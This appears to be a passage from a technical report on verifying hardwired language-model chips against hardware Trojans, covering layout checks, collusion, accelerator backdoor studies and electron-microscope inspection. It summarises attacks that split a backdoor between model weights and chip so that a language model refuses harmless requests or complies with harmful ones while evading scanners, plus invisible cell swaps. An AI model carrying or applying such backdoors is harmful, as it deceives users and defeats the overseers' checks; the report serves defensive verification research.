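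Equivalence checking and LVS prove only that a design agrees with a reference, and the reference may be wrong. If a conversion program swaps the first two weights in the table above, then uses the swapped list to produce both the reference circuit and the ROM pattern, LVS will report a perfect match. A Trojan in the engineers' original code will also pass every later comparison, because each version of the design includes it. Comparing the finished silicon with the layout doesn't solve this either, because that method assumes that the layout is benign, as *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) states.

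An examiner who has the quantised weights and the encoding can check the weights against an independent reference. The examiner writes a separate program to generate the expected ROM pattern, then compares that pattern with the layout.

The rest of the chip has no such public reference. In the HNLPU, the blocks that hold the weights occupy 69 per cent of each chip, and the remainder includes memory, attention circuits and communication links. The control unit, which schedules the chip's work, takes up 0.02 of 827 square millimetres, so a harmful change there could be physically tiny. Somebody has to read the code for these parts and judge whether everything in it has a legitimate purpose.

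AI systems may be able to do some of this reading. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used a language-model workflow to examine one module of an open accelerator design from Nvidia. The module receives configuration requests and passes them to other parts of the chip. In simulation, 30 of 31 test requests reached internal units without any check on who had sent them, and the other went to an unused address. Whether an attacker could exploit this depends on the rest of the chip. The result is useful, but an ordinary weakness in one module with public code is much easier to find than a Trojan hidden in a confidential design.

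### Purchased blocks and design software

Even the design company may not know everything in its layout. Chip designers routinely buy ready-made blocks, such as memory interfaces, because designing and testing their own would take too long. Vendors often deliver these blocks as encrypted code or finished layout, and the buyer may check little more than how they connect to the rest of the chip. Taalas had only 24 people when it announced the HC1, and Bajic writes that the company relies on external partners but does not name them. An examiner would need a list of all the outside blocks and, for each one, either the source code or some other reason to trust the vendor.

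Compromised design software could also add circuitry that no engineer wrote. Liu and colleagues used commercial programs to turn their code into cells and lay them out, and a memory compiler to generate the chip's SRAM. Equivalence checking should catch additions made after the code was finished, provided the checking tool is itself sound. Using a checker from a different vendor reduces the risk that one compromised supplier controls both the design software and the checker.

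### A contest over 7-nanometre layouts

A layout that passes every check can still be easy to tamper with afterwards. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested whether designers could prevent this. Four blue teams with 23 designers in total tried to protect the layouts of six cryptographic circuits. A red team of three experts then tried to insert 36 Trojans, acting as dishonest foundry engineers with access to the layout files. The organisers used an academic model of a 7-nanometre process because they could open the contest to everyone only if the process data was freely available.

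An added circuit needs empty space for its cells and free tracks for its wires. The blue teams shrank the layouts, moved cells and filled gaps with extra components. Their layouts still had to run at the required speed, obey every design rule and remain logically equivalent to the originals. No team eliminated all the free space from any circuit. The winning team removed every gap of 20 or more adjacent empty sites from a circuit for the CAST cipher, but the red team still fitted a Trojan that leaks data into that layout without breaking a design rule.

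After the contest, the red team improved its methods and tried all 36 Trojans on the best layouts from the top three teams. Knechtel and colleagues report that 18 of the 108 combinations had no violations of any kind, while the other 90 broke design rules. An attacker would normally have to repair those faults before the foundry could make the chip. Protecting the layout made tampering harder but did not rule it out.

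The contest used layout files, not manufactured chips, and its circuits had between about 10,000 and 264,000 cells, far fewer than a model chip. One rule made the defenders' task easier by banning filler cells, which ordinary layouts contain and which an attacker can often remove without affecting the circuit. A hardwired model chip may also have plenty of spare room. In the HNLPU, the weight wiring fills less than 70 per cent of the available capacity even at its densest point, which makes the chip easier to manufacture but leaves free tracks that an attacker could use.

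*TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines denser layouts with logic locking, which adds gates that work correctly only after a trusted party loads a secret key into the finished chip. The foundry doesn't have the key, so it can't fully understand the circuit it would have to alter. The method resisted Trojan insertion in the paper's tests. But an outside examiner would also need the key to confirm what the locked circuit computes.

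### When companies collude

Several companies could also collude to hide a Trojan. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates this threat from 0 to 10. It considers three stages at which someone can add Trojan circuitry: design, integration (when engineers combine in-house and purchased blocks) and manufacture. The threat is 10 if people at all three stages collude, 8 if only those in design and integration do, and 6 if only those in integration and manufacture do.

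Designers rank as more dangerous than manufacturers because they know the circuit well enough to pick a trigger that almost never occurs in testing. A manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to detect. Rekhi and colleagues also call testing a critical stage, since a compromised tester could let altered chips through. The scores are judgements about which combinations are worse and do not measure by how much.

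With a hardwired model chip, collusion may not even be necessary. Taalas both rounded the weights and designed the HC1, so one company controlled much of the work that the NIST paper divides between designer and integrator. Such a company also produces the reference designs for its own equivalence and LVS checks. Those checks can reassure a buyer only if an independent examiner repeats them with a ROM pattern generated from the disclosed weights and separately reviews the remaining circuitry. The foundry would then have to confirm, by comparing hashes, that it received the same layout file the examiner checked.

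## Hidden triggers added during design or manufacture

A hidden trigger can also come from a hardware Trojan. Researchers have demonstrated such Trojans for ordinary AI accelerators, which load their weights from memory. The main studies did not use hardwired model chips, so their results apply only partly to those chips.

### The parts of a Trojan

A hardware Trojan usually has a trigger circuit, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which then makes the attacker's change. In a general-purpose processor, the payload might give an ordinary program full control of the machine. In a model chip, it might change the values passed between two layers, so that the model refuses a harmless request or gives a false answer.

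According to *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016), a more elaborate trigger is less likely to go off by accident during testing, but its extra circuitry makes the Trojan easier to find by inspecting or measuring the chip.

An attacker at a foundry has fewer options than a designer. Yang and colleagues assume the attacker can alter existing circuits or use empty space, but can't enlarge the chip or move its components. The attacker also has to work out what the wires do. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues noted in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that most published Trojans were added to the engineers' code, and that a foundry might find it impractical to fit the same circuits into a finished layout. The contest over 7-nanometre layouts suggests that adding Trojans at this stage is difficult but sometimes possible.

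### Where a Trojan could sit in a hardwired model chip

The simplest way to add a hidden trigger would be to alter the weights stored in the chip's ROM. The hidden behaviour would then work like a backdoor trained into a model. The change needs no extra circuitry, but a full comparison of the ROM with the claimed weights would reveal it.

Added logic is harder to find because the ROM can be correct. The extra circuit could be in the parts of the chip that move data, perform attention or control the schedule, none of which have a public reference. In Li's architecture, the weights are themselves circuits, so an altered weight can't be clearly distinguished from added logic.

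The third place is the writable memory, which holds the key-value cache and any adapters. In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) showed that flipping a single bit in the cache of a running model could push it towards an answer the attacker had chosen. This worked on five open language models in classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed set of answers. The researchers changed the stored value directly to imitate a memory fault, so this was not a hardware Trojan. The attack is still relevant to a chip like the HC1 because it leaves the weights unchanged and lasts only as long as the cached value, so checking the ROM would not reveal it.

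### How small a change can be

Becker and colleagues inserted Trojans, or hidden malicious changes, into ordinary digital circuits without adding any transistors or wires. They changed only the dopants, the impurities that determine how each region of silicon conducts. One target was a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which produces 128-bit numbers for use as secret keys. The Trojan made these numbers depend on far fewer unpredictable bits, and the attacker could choose how many. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of NIST randomness tests.

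Schneier on Security's *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips* gives the example of reducing a chip's randomness to 32 bits, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all. It adds that an attacker could make the change as late as mask production, in which case an earlier check of the layout would find nothing wrong.

However, dopant changes can only modify existing circuits, so Yang and colleagues consider them poorly suited to complicated triggers and more likely to show up in functional tests. A random number generator is an unusually good target because nobody knows what its output should be. A language model that misbehaved all the time, by contrast, would be much easier to notice.

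Yang and colleagues manufactured a version of the OR1200, an open-source processor, with a Trojan that can be as small as one gate. A specially written program could activate the Trojan and gain full privileges, while a varied set of ordinary test programs did not set it off. The trigger relied on a gradual build-up of electric charge, which digital design checks do not model. The team had the chip made partly because existing tools could not simulate the complete attack. A fabricated chip is stronger evidence than a simulation, but this processor was small, and the attackers could work from published specifications.

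*On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) later proposed a way to detect Trojans of this type from within the chip. Becker and colleagues had already objected that an attacker who can alter a chip may also be able to alter any detection circuitry on it.

### Trojans in AI accelerators

Clements and Lao (2018) present *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* as the first work on this subject. Three later studies are more relevant to model chips. In *Evil from Within* (2024), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put a backdoor entirely inside an accelerator. In *HAMLOCK* (2025), Amgain, Lobo and colleagues split a backdoor between the model and the chip. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) extends the split method to language models.

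| Study | Model attacked | State of the hardware | Success when the trigger is present | Added hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Traffic-sign classifier | Ran on an FPGA | 78% | 0.24% more circuitry |
| Amgain and colleagues, *HAMLOCK* | Image classifiers | Design for a 45-nanometre process, not manufactured | 93–100% | Up to 0.10% more area and 3.4% more power |
| Amgain and colleagues, language models | GPT2-XL, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-2-7B | Design for an FPGA | 82–99.9% | 4 logic blocks on top of about 233,000, and 0.07% more power |

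#### A backdoor inside the accelerator

Warnecke and colleagues added a hardware Trojan to a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx. The accelerator receives a model's weights in portions, and the Trojan replaced 30 weights as they arrived. When a stop sign carried the trigger, a pattern covering 6.25 per cent of the image, the system usually read it as a right-of-way sign. On other images, its accuracy stayed at about 94 per cent, the same as the clean quantised model's. The model file never changed, so a hash check would not have detected the Trojan.

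The paper gives the 30 weights as 0.069 per cent of the model's parameters, but that percentage fits only the network's last layer, which has about 44,000 weights. The whole network has millions. In tests without the accelerator, the number of changed weights needed ranged from five for a face-recognition network to about 500 or more for several other networks. These results don't show how many a language model would need.

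An examiner who checks only part of a ROM may miss alterations to so few weights. If an attacker altered 30 weights in a hardwired chip and an examiner checked a random 1 per cent of all the weights, the examiner would miss every altered weight about 74 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰). With a 10 per cent sample, the figure falls to about 4 per cent.

The makers of an ordinary accelerator rarely know which model it will run, so the Trojan stayed inactive until someone loaded the replacement weights after delivery. The attacker therefore needed access to the hardware twice, and no test of the accelerator's outputs before the weights were loaded could have revealed the backdoor. A hardwired chip's model is fixed before manufacture, so an attacker might need access only once. However, the attacker would have no stream of incoming weights to intercept, and an examiner would have a fixed pattern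 to check.

Warnecke and colleagues argue that existing defences would fail against their Trojan, but they did not test those defences. They accept that comparing many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the same quantised model in software could show that something was wrong, though it would not identify the trigger.

#### A backdoor split between model and chip

HAMLOCK splits a backdoor between the model and the chip, and neither half does anything harmful alone. The attacker alters up to three neurons, the small units of a network, so that they react strongly to the trigger. The model still classifies the image correctly. On a compromised chip, a small circuit called a hardware Trojan detects the reaction and forces the answer the attacker wants. Without the Trojan, the altered models gave that answer for at most 0.6 per cent of triggered images. Their accuracy on normal images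 fell by less than three percentage points.

Amgain and colleagues tested the altered models against several defences. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two methods for detecting backdoored models, flagged none of them, but this is weak evidence that the split design is harder to detect, because both methods also missed the conventional backdoor that the team used for comparison. Two other methods, which look inside the network for signs that an input contains a trigger, caught the conventional backdoor on 81 to 100 per cent of triggered images but did no better than chance against HAMLOCK. The attack still succeeded at least 89 per cent of the time after retraining or pruning, which removes little-used neurons.

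The paper's abstract also calls the hardware Trojan undetectable, but the team ran no hardware tests. The claim rests on the Trojan's small size. The added circuit takes up at most about 100 square micrometres in a 45-nanometre process, whatever chip it is in. On a chip as large as the HC1, that would be about one eight-millionth of the area, and less in a newer process. Measuring the whole chip's power use would be unlikely to reveal it. Comparing the chip with its layout could still reveal it, because that method examines each region separately.

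HAMLOCK also describes triggers that involve time, such as a set number of uses. A chip with such a Trojan could pass any test that ended too early, even if the tester used the right input. The paper reports no experiments on these triggers, but it does show that a chip can require two separate patterns at once before it acts.

#### The extension to language models

In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, a co-author of HAMLOCK, said he expected the method to work on language models. The November 2026 paper supports this. The researchers altered each model to either express negative views on a chosen topic, refuse harmless requests, or comply with harmful ones. Without the Trojan, triggered prompts produced the planned behaviour at most 9.4 per cent of the time. The attack also worked on the much larger Llama-2-70B, succeeding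 78 to 96 per cent of the time.

The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which found most of the backdoored models in earlier tests, did not recover a trigger from any of these. It looks for a link between a trigger and a response, but the altered weights do not contain a complete link. Fine-tuning with a method meant to remove backdoors left attack success rates at 84 per cent or higher. BEAT, a defence that sends prompts to the complete system and studies the replies, worked in part. It caught 93 to 97 per cent of triggered prompts in one version of the jailbreak attack, but only 5 to 12 per cent in another.

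In some tests the trigger was a word the model wrote while answering, rather than one in the user's prompt. After writing it, the model refused to continue in more than 99 per cent of cases. Filtering prompts for known triggers would not stop this.

There is less evidence on the hardware. The team added the Trojan to an open-source design for a language model with about 260,000 weights. Llama-2-7B has more than 25,000 times as many, so the success rates for the larger models presumably come from imitating the Trojan in software. In simulation, between 50,000 and 100,000 random inputs failed to activate the payload. The paper reports that automated tools for finding Trojans in chip designs are poorly suited to detecting this one. It includes no power measurements or other tests on physical hardware.

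### What a clean scan leaves open

A clean result for either the weights or the circuitry is not evidence that the other is clean. If a backdoor is split between the two, a scan of the weights can miss the half of the attack they contain.

How much comparing the ROM would help depends on when the attacker altered the weights. Suppose a customer trains a clean model, records the quantised weights and sends them to a chip designer, who changes a few neurons. A full comparison would reveal that the ROM differs from the customer's record. But if the customer downloads a model that already contains the changes, the altered weights become the claimed weights, so the ROM matches them. The scan finds no backdoor either. The only remaining evidence is a very small circuit elsewhere on the chip, which an examiner could find only by reviewing the rest of the layout and confirming that the silicon matches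 it.

Amgain and colleagues call for tools that check the model and the hardware together, for instance by comparing the chip's layout with the path that data takes through the compiled model. Help Net Security describes this as an open research problem. Bhunia told the outlet that an effective defence could combine verifying the fabricated silicon with monitoring the model's internal behaviour during use. On a hardwired chip, however, the circuit that exports the model's internal values for monitoring would itself be part of the suspect hardware.

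### How likely is such an attack?

Publicly confirmed cases are scarce. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in practice. Communications of the ACM commented that the danger had been theoretical until Yang and colleagues presented their processor in 2016, and that chip was a demonstration. HAMLOCK acknowledges that incidents in AI accelerators have not been widely observed, but says backdoors have been documented in military-grade FPGAs and in secure boot modules, which check a device's software when it starts.

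Neither example is a clear case of sabotage. In the first, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported in a 2012 paper that they had found an undocumented way into an FPGA that Microsemi sold for military and other uses. Microsemi replied that this was a factory test facility, which it disabled in the chips it shipped, and denied having designed a way around the security. An attacker could exploit a leftover test feature, but its existence doesn't show that anyone planted it to cause harm. In the second, researchers showed in 2019 how an attacker could alter the configuration of an FPGA that helps protect the boot process in Cisco equipment. This was a serious vulnerability, but the researchers had not found a Trojan already inserted by someone else.

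The most famous disputed case is an October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek report that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report. Bloomberg stood by it but did not produce one of the chips. Even if the report was accurate, the attackers added a separate component rather than altering the circuitry inside an existing chip.

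The lack of confirmed hardware Trojans is only weak evidence that they are absent. A well-designed Trojan stays hidden in normal use, and few people look for one because the most thorough inspection is expensive and destroys the chip.

There are better reasons to expect attackers to choose other methods first. Warnecke and colleagues say their attack requires significant capabilities, which they think nation-states and multinational corporations could have. By contrast, HAMLOCK describes backdoors in model weights as "exceptionally easy" to create. An attacker who can publish a poisoned model or change the server's software doesn't need a foundry. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists another route, in which an attacker with physical access reads unencrypted traffic between a server and its accelerator card. In a hardwired system, this traffic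 would not include the fixed weights but could include users' prompts and the model's replies.

Sellers have also substituted whole chips. Becker and colleagues cite VisionTech, a chip broker charged in 2010 with selling fakes, many of them intended for critical systems such as train brakes, F-16 radar and missile defence. Such fakes can be dangerous even without a hidden trigger. Someone in the supply chain could similarly replace hardwired model chips with chips that hold a different model.

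## Comparing the finished silicon with its layout under an electron microscope

If the examiner and the foundry have layout files with the same hash, they agree on what the foundry should make. Somebody at the foundry or the mask shop could still change the design afterwards. The most direct way to find such a change is to open a finished chip, photograph its circuitry and compare the pictures with the layout. This destroys the chip, so the result applies to other chips only to the extent that the opened ones are representative.

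### From a chip to a set of pictures

The smallest structures on a modern chip are much smaller than the wavelength of visible light, so an ordinary microscope can't show them. A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across a surface and builds a picture from the electrons that come back. It shows little below the surface, so the inspector first has to expose the layer of interest.

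An inspector can delayer the chip, removing the layers one at a time from the top and photographing each. Puschner and colleagues used a shorter method in their 2023 study. They removed material from the underside of the chip until they exposed its lowest layers, which contain the standard cells. In a picture taken from behind, the silicon is dark, the insulating trenches between transistors are grey and the vias are bright dots, but the wiring higher up doesn't appear.

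The microscope takes several thousand pictures, which software stitches together. Neighbouring pictures overlap by 10 per cent in the study's public dataset, which Puschner, Moos and colleagues describe in *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*. The stitched image is then matched to the layout, which gives the position, size and type of every cell. The view from behind is a mirror image, and small stitching errors had turned the rectangular chip into a slight trapezoid, so the software had to correct the perspective as well as the scale and rotation. According to the documentation for emsec's *ChipSuite*, the program the team released, an operator also has to correct remaining offsets and set brightness thresholds for each chip.

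The software can then cut out the picture of each cell and test it. Filler cells, which occupy empty space, contain no logic and look almost blank. If the layout shows a filler cell but the picture shows vias, somebody may have added a logic cell there. For a working cell, the software compares the picture with a reference picture of the same cell type and flags the cell if the two differ too much. A person then looks at the flagged cells. *EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022) describes another system that searches SEM images for cells that a foundry has added, deleted or changed.

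Some inspection methods need a golden chip, a sample trusted to be unmodified. Puschner and colleagues didn't need one, because they used the layout to find cells that should be identical and took the reference pictures from the chip under inspection. They also didn't need drawings of the inside of each cell. The layouts in their dataset contain only the outlines of the cells and an anonymous label for each type. Working without the drawings would help an outside examiner, since foundries keep their cell libraries confidential. But if someone had altered every cell of one type in the same way, the reference picture would contain the alteration too, and the comparison would probably miss it.

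### A test on four chips

The 2023 study covered chips made in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. The team had both the chips and their layouts because one member, Thorben Moos, had designed the chips during his doctoral research. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that nobody can add a Trojan to a finished chip, so the researchers altered the layouts instead. Wherever they edited a layout, it differed from the chip, just as it would if a foundry had altered the chip.

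A red team made ten changes to each layout at random positions. Four of the ten replaced a working cell in the layout with a filler cell, so that the chip appeared to have an added cell. The other six replaced a working cell in the layout with a different one of the same size, so that the chip appeared to have a replaced cell. A blue team then had to find the 40 changes among about 3.4 million cells.

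| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
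| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Added cells were easier to find because a filler cell looks different from a working one.

The university reports about 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million standard cells, or roughly one in 3,000. (The total of 3.4 million presumably includes the filler cells.) A person can review 500 pictures in about a day. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, and on the 28-nanometre chip a single speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, expects better results in a clean room with microscopes designed for photographing chips.

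For the older processes, this is good evidence that the method works on complete digital chips. The evidence at 28 nanometres is much weaker, because finding three of six replacements is consistent with a true detection rate between about 12 and 88 per cent. The red team also chose its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would look for a replacement that is hard to see.

### Cells that look the same

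The 2023 study couldn't establish whether the three misses came from poor images or from cells that really look alike. A better microscope would solve only the first problem. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., March 2026) re-examined the same images to find out. Three of the six researchers had also worked on the 2023 study.

The researchers reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. To filter out dust and noise, they overlaid 50 examples of each cell type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which gave one pattern per type. They then slid pairs of patterns over each other to find the best fit, counting two vias as matching if they lay within half of the chip's minimum feature spacing. The similarity score is the number of matched positions divided by the total number of positions found in either pattern.

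Their worked example compares OR2-D0 and OR2-D1, two versions of a circuit that computes the OR of two inputs. Twelve vias match. OR2-D1 has two vias that OR2-D0 lacks, and one further via in each cell is too far from its counterpart to count as a match. That makes four unmatched positions, so the score is 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

Dorschel and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of cell types that have the same width but different functions. An attacker can't simply swap cells of different widths, and would gain nothing by swapping cells with the same function.

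| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity score | 0.35 | 0.373 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| Pairs with a score of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Replaced cells missed by the new method | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| False alarms from the new method | 30 | more than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

Cells in the 28-nanometre library look more alike on average, and the method can't distinguish the cells in five pairs. Four pairs consist of an inverter, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The fifth consists of an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they match. Dorschel and colleagues call such pairs invisible inversions. The nine cell types involved account for about 9,600 of the chip's 1.47 million cells, which is well under 1 per cent, but an attacker may need only a few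 of them.

Sharper images of the same kind would not remove this limit, because it comes partly from the cells themselves. Delayering the chip from the front would help distinguish some pairs of cells, but the lowest metal layer would show little or no difference between an XOR gate and an XNOR gate with identical via patterns.

Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become harder to tell apart as processes shrink. This is plausible because smaller processes require more regular patterns, but the dataset contains only one library of each size. The 65-nanometre library has no identical pair while the older 90-nanometre one does, so size isn't the only factor. Dorschel and colleagues also cite another team's study, which found many similar cells in a 55-nanometre library but no identical via patterns. Nobody has published the same analysis for a process as small as the HC1's.

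#### How well the new method finds changes

Dorschel and colleagues also used the via patterns to improve their search for replaced cells. Their software flags any cell that fits another type clearly better than the type named in the layout. A speck of dust usually makes a cell fit every type worse, so dust is less likely to cause a false alarm.

On the original challenge, this method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first study had missed. It also cut false alarms on the 28-nanometre chip from 343 to 91. On the 65-nanometre chip, it produced more than 5,000 false alarms, compared with six for the old method, because it misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues' figures show fewer false alarms on only two of the four chips, although they report a reduction on three. On the 40-nanometre chip, false alarms rose from 11 to 16. They recommend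 using both methods together because the old one works better where vias are hard to pick out.

The perfect score depended on which cells the red team happened to replace. In a harder test, the researchers took the ten most similar pairs of cell types in each library and treated every cell of one type as if the layout specified the other. At 90 nanometres, the method missed almost no changes except in the most similar pair. At 65 nanometres, it missed up to about a fifth of the changes in eight pairs and about half in the other two. At 28 nanometres, it missed a large share in the five identical pairs but was much more reliable in the other five.

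#### What an attacker could do with them

Dorschel and colleagues tested whether such small changes could do serious harm by preparing altered layouts of Ibex, an open-source processor, in the 65- and 28-nanometre processes. Swapping a few cells made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges, which would let ordinary software read secret keys. The original layouts had passed the standard design-rule and layout-versus-schematic checks, and the swaps required no wiring changes.

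The team didn't manufacture these processors. It based its conclusion that an inspector would miss the changes on the 2023 dataset, which contains pictures of nearly all the cells involved. The Trojan also has no trigger, so it would be exposed as soon as a program tried something the processor should forbid. Dorschel and colleagues expect a version with a trigger to need many more replaced cells, which would give an inspector more chances to find one.

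### Keeping lookalike cells out of the design

The design company can avoid this problem by telling its design software not to use the lookalike cells. The software then builds the same logic from other cells. Dorschel and colleagues barred all nine cell types in the five identical pairs from the 28-nanometre processor. The design needed 0.013 per cent more area and 0.022 per cent more power, and its timing worsened by 0.047 per cent.

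An attacker at the foundry could still use the barred cells, because they remain in the foundry's library. But no cell in the finished design would look like them, so an inspector could see the replacement. Each library needs analysing only once, either from pictures of a chip or, at lower cost, from the library's own files if the foundry shares them. Dorschel and colleagues also ask foundries to give each cell type in future libraries a unique via pattern.

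The overhead might be higher for a hardwired model chip, because adders rely heavily on XOR gates and both the HNLPU and Li's architecture consist largely of adders. Nobody has published a measurement for such a design. Designers also have to make this decision before the layout is final, so it can't help with chips that already exist.

The HC1 raises a different difficulty, because many of its shapes may not be in any foundry library. Bajic told The Next Platform that Taalas designed the chip from scratch and drew much of it by hand, transistor by transistor. An inspector would then have to ask Taalas (now part of AMD) for the drawings or learn the shapes from the chip. Learning them should be easiest in the ROM, where a few shapes presumably repeat billions of times. Someone would also have to check whether any of Taalas's own cells look alike.

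### Changes that the pictures don't show

Both studies assume that the layout is harmless when it leaves the design company, so neither covers a Trojan that came from an employee there, a compromised design program or a purchased block.

Dorschel and colleagues also assume that the attacker can only exchange one cell for another from the same library. They argue that this is realistic, because a single person with access to the files could do it without disturbing the foundry's normal work. Their results don't cover an attacker who changes how the foundry processes the wafers, for example by making the dopant changes that Becker and colleagues described in 2013, which leave every shape on the chip as it was.

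Electron microscopes can detect dopant changes under the right conditions. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara et al., 2014), a direct reply to the 2013 work, showed that regions with different dopants differed in brightness in SEM images of a test chip whose upper layers had been removed.

*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) accepts that imaging can reveal dopant Trojans in theory but calls it extremely difficult in practice for large modern designs. Dorschel and colleagues likewise expect uniformly good dopant images of a whole chip to be expensive and hard to obtain, and recommend the technique only where the stakes justify it. They think dopant imaging could also distinguish some of the cells that look identical in ordinary images. An inspector might therefore save money by using it only on those cells,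 although nobody has tested this on the 2023 chips.

### Where the weights would be visible

None of these experiments involved a chip with a model in its wiring, so what follows is inference from the published designs. One inspection would not be enough. Images of the lowest layers can show whether the logic cells are correct, but in all three designs the weights depend at least partly on the wiring above those layers.

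The limits of backside inspection are clearest for the HNLPU. Its weights are all in the wiring of the upper metal layers, so the cells seen from the back could all match the layout even if the chip held the wrong model.

The same probably applies to the HC1, because only two metal layers differ from one model to the next and the transistors stay the same. Taalas hasn't published which two. TechInsights' *Qualcomm Snapdragon AR2 Gen 1 Floorplan Quick Look Analysis* (2025) reports 14 metal layers on another chip made in TSMC's N6 process, which is a rough guide to how many the HC1 might have.

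In Li's architecture, the weights are logic circuits, so backside pictures would reveal part of each weight. But a shift is made only by how the wires are connected. Adding a quarter of the input to an eighth of it multiplies the input by 0.375, while adding a half to an eighth multiplies it by 0.625. Both take one adder, and the two circuits could differ only in their wiring.

To check the weights, an inspector would have to expose the relevant metal layers, most likely by delayering the chip from the top, and compare them with the pattern generated from the claimed weights. The inspector would probably need a second chip, because preparing the first from behind destroys it. In the HNLPU, these layers are near the top and have relatively large features, so they should be easier to reach and photograph than the transistors. The inspector would also have to check the vias between the layers,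 since a missing via can disconnect a wire that looks correct.

Comparing a mask ROM with its layout could be simpler than searching for replaced cells, because only a few shapes are possible at each position and the inspector knows from the claimed weights which one should be there. If the designer chose shapes that look clearly different, such as the presence or absence of a via, the inspector would be able to see a replacement.

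The number of positions to compare is the harder problem. If software misread one weight in a million, it would report about 8,000 false differences on a chip with 8 billion weights. The inspector could photograph those positions again, but only before removing the layer. Checking a small sample of the weights would save time but could easily miss a change as small as the one in Warnecke and colleagues' accelerator attack, which replaced 30 weights.

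An inspector with complete pictures of the weight layers and the encoding would also have the whole model, so the owner of a secret model would have to trust the inspector with it.

### From six square millimetres to 815

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a teardown, a photograph of the bare silicon or an electron-microscope inspection of the HC1, the only hardwired language-model chip known to exist as silicon. Even its area of 815 square millimetres comes from Taalas itself. TechInsights' work on the Qualcomm processor shows that commercial laboratories can open N6 chips and count their layers, but checking every cell is much more demanding.

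The 2023 study examined a total of just under 6 square millimetres across four chips. The HC1 is about 137 times as large as that total, and 847 times as large as the area examined on the 28-nanometre chip. Photographing that area took 36 hours. At the same speed, one microscope would need about 30,500 hours, or three and a half years, to photograph a single layer of the HC1.

That estimate assumes the level of detail the team used at 28 nanometres, which produced noisy pictures. The HC1's features are smaller. Halving the width of each pixel would quadruple the number of pixels and raise the time to about 14 years, if the microscope spent as long on each one. Faster microscopes would shorten the work, and several laboratories could share it by examining different parts of different chips. Sharing it this way would find a change present in every chip but could miss one made to only a few.

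Storage and computing are less of an obstacle. The 2023 dataset takes up about 300 gibibytes, according to emsec, so one layer of the HC1 would need around 40 tebibytes at the same level of detail. Walendy, e7p and Becker note in *Unlocking Hardware Security* that taking the pictures requires advanced laboratory equipment but that ordinary computers can analyse them. Dorschel and colleagues did all their computing on a laptop. The slowest step, finding the vias in the 28-nanometre images, took 20 hours and is easy to split between many machines.

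People would still have to review the false alarms. The first study produced 360 on the 28-nanometre chip, or about 25 for every 100,000 cells. Taalas hasn't published how many logic cells the HC1 contains, but a chip with 100 million would produce about 25,000 false alarms at that rate. Reviewing them at one minute each would take one person about ten working weeks. The later method's rate for replaced cells would reduce the number to about 6,000. The inspector would also have to look again at any cells covered by dust, because an unreadable cell could contain a real change.

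## Inspecting chips without destroying them, and deciding how many to open

Delayering destroys a chip, so no chip in service has been fully inspected. How much an inspector can learn about the chips in service by opening others depends on how many chips an attacker altered, how many the inspector opens, and who chooses which ones to open.

### Changes to every chip and changes to a few

A foundry normally uses the same photomasks for every wafer in a production run. If somebody alters a mask, every chip made with that mask has the change, so an inspector could find it by opening any one of them. Opening a second chip helps if dust covered the altered spot on the first.

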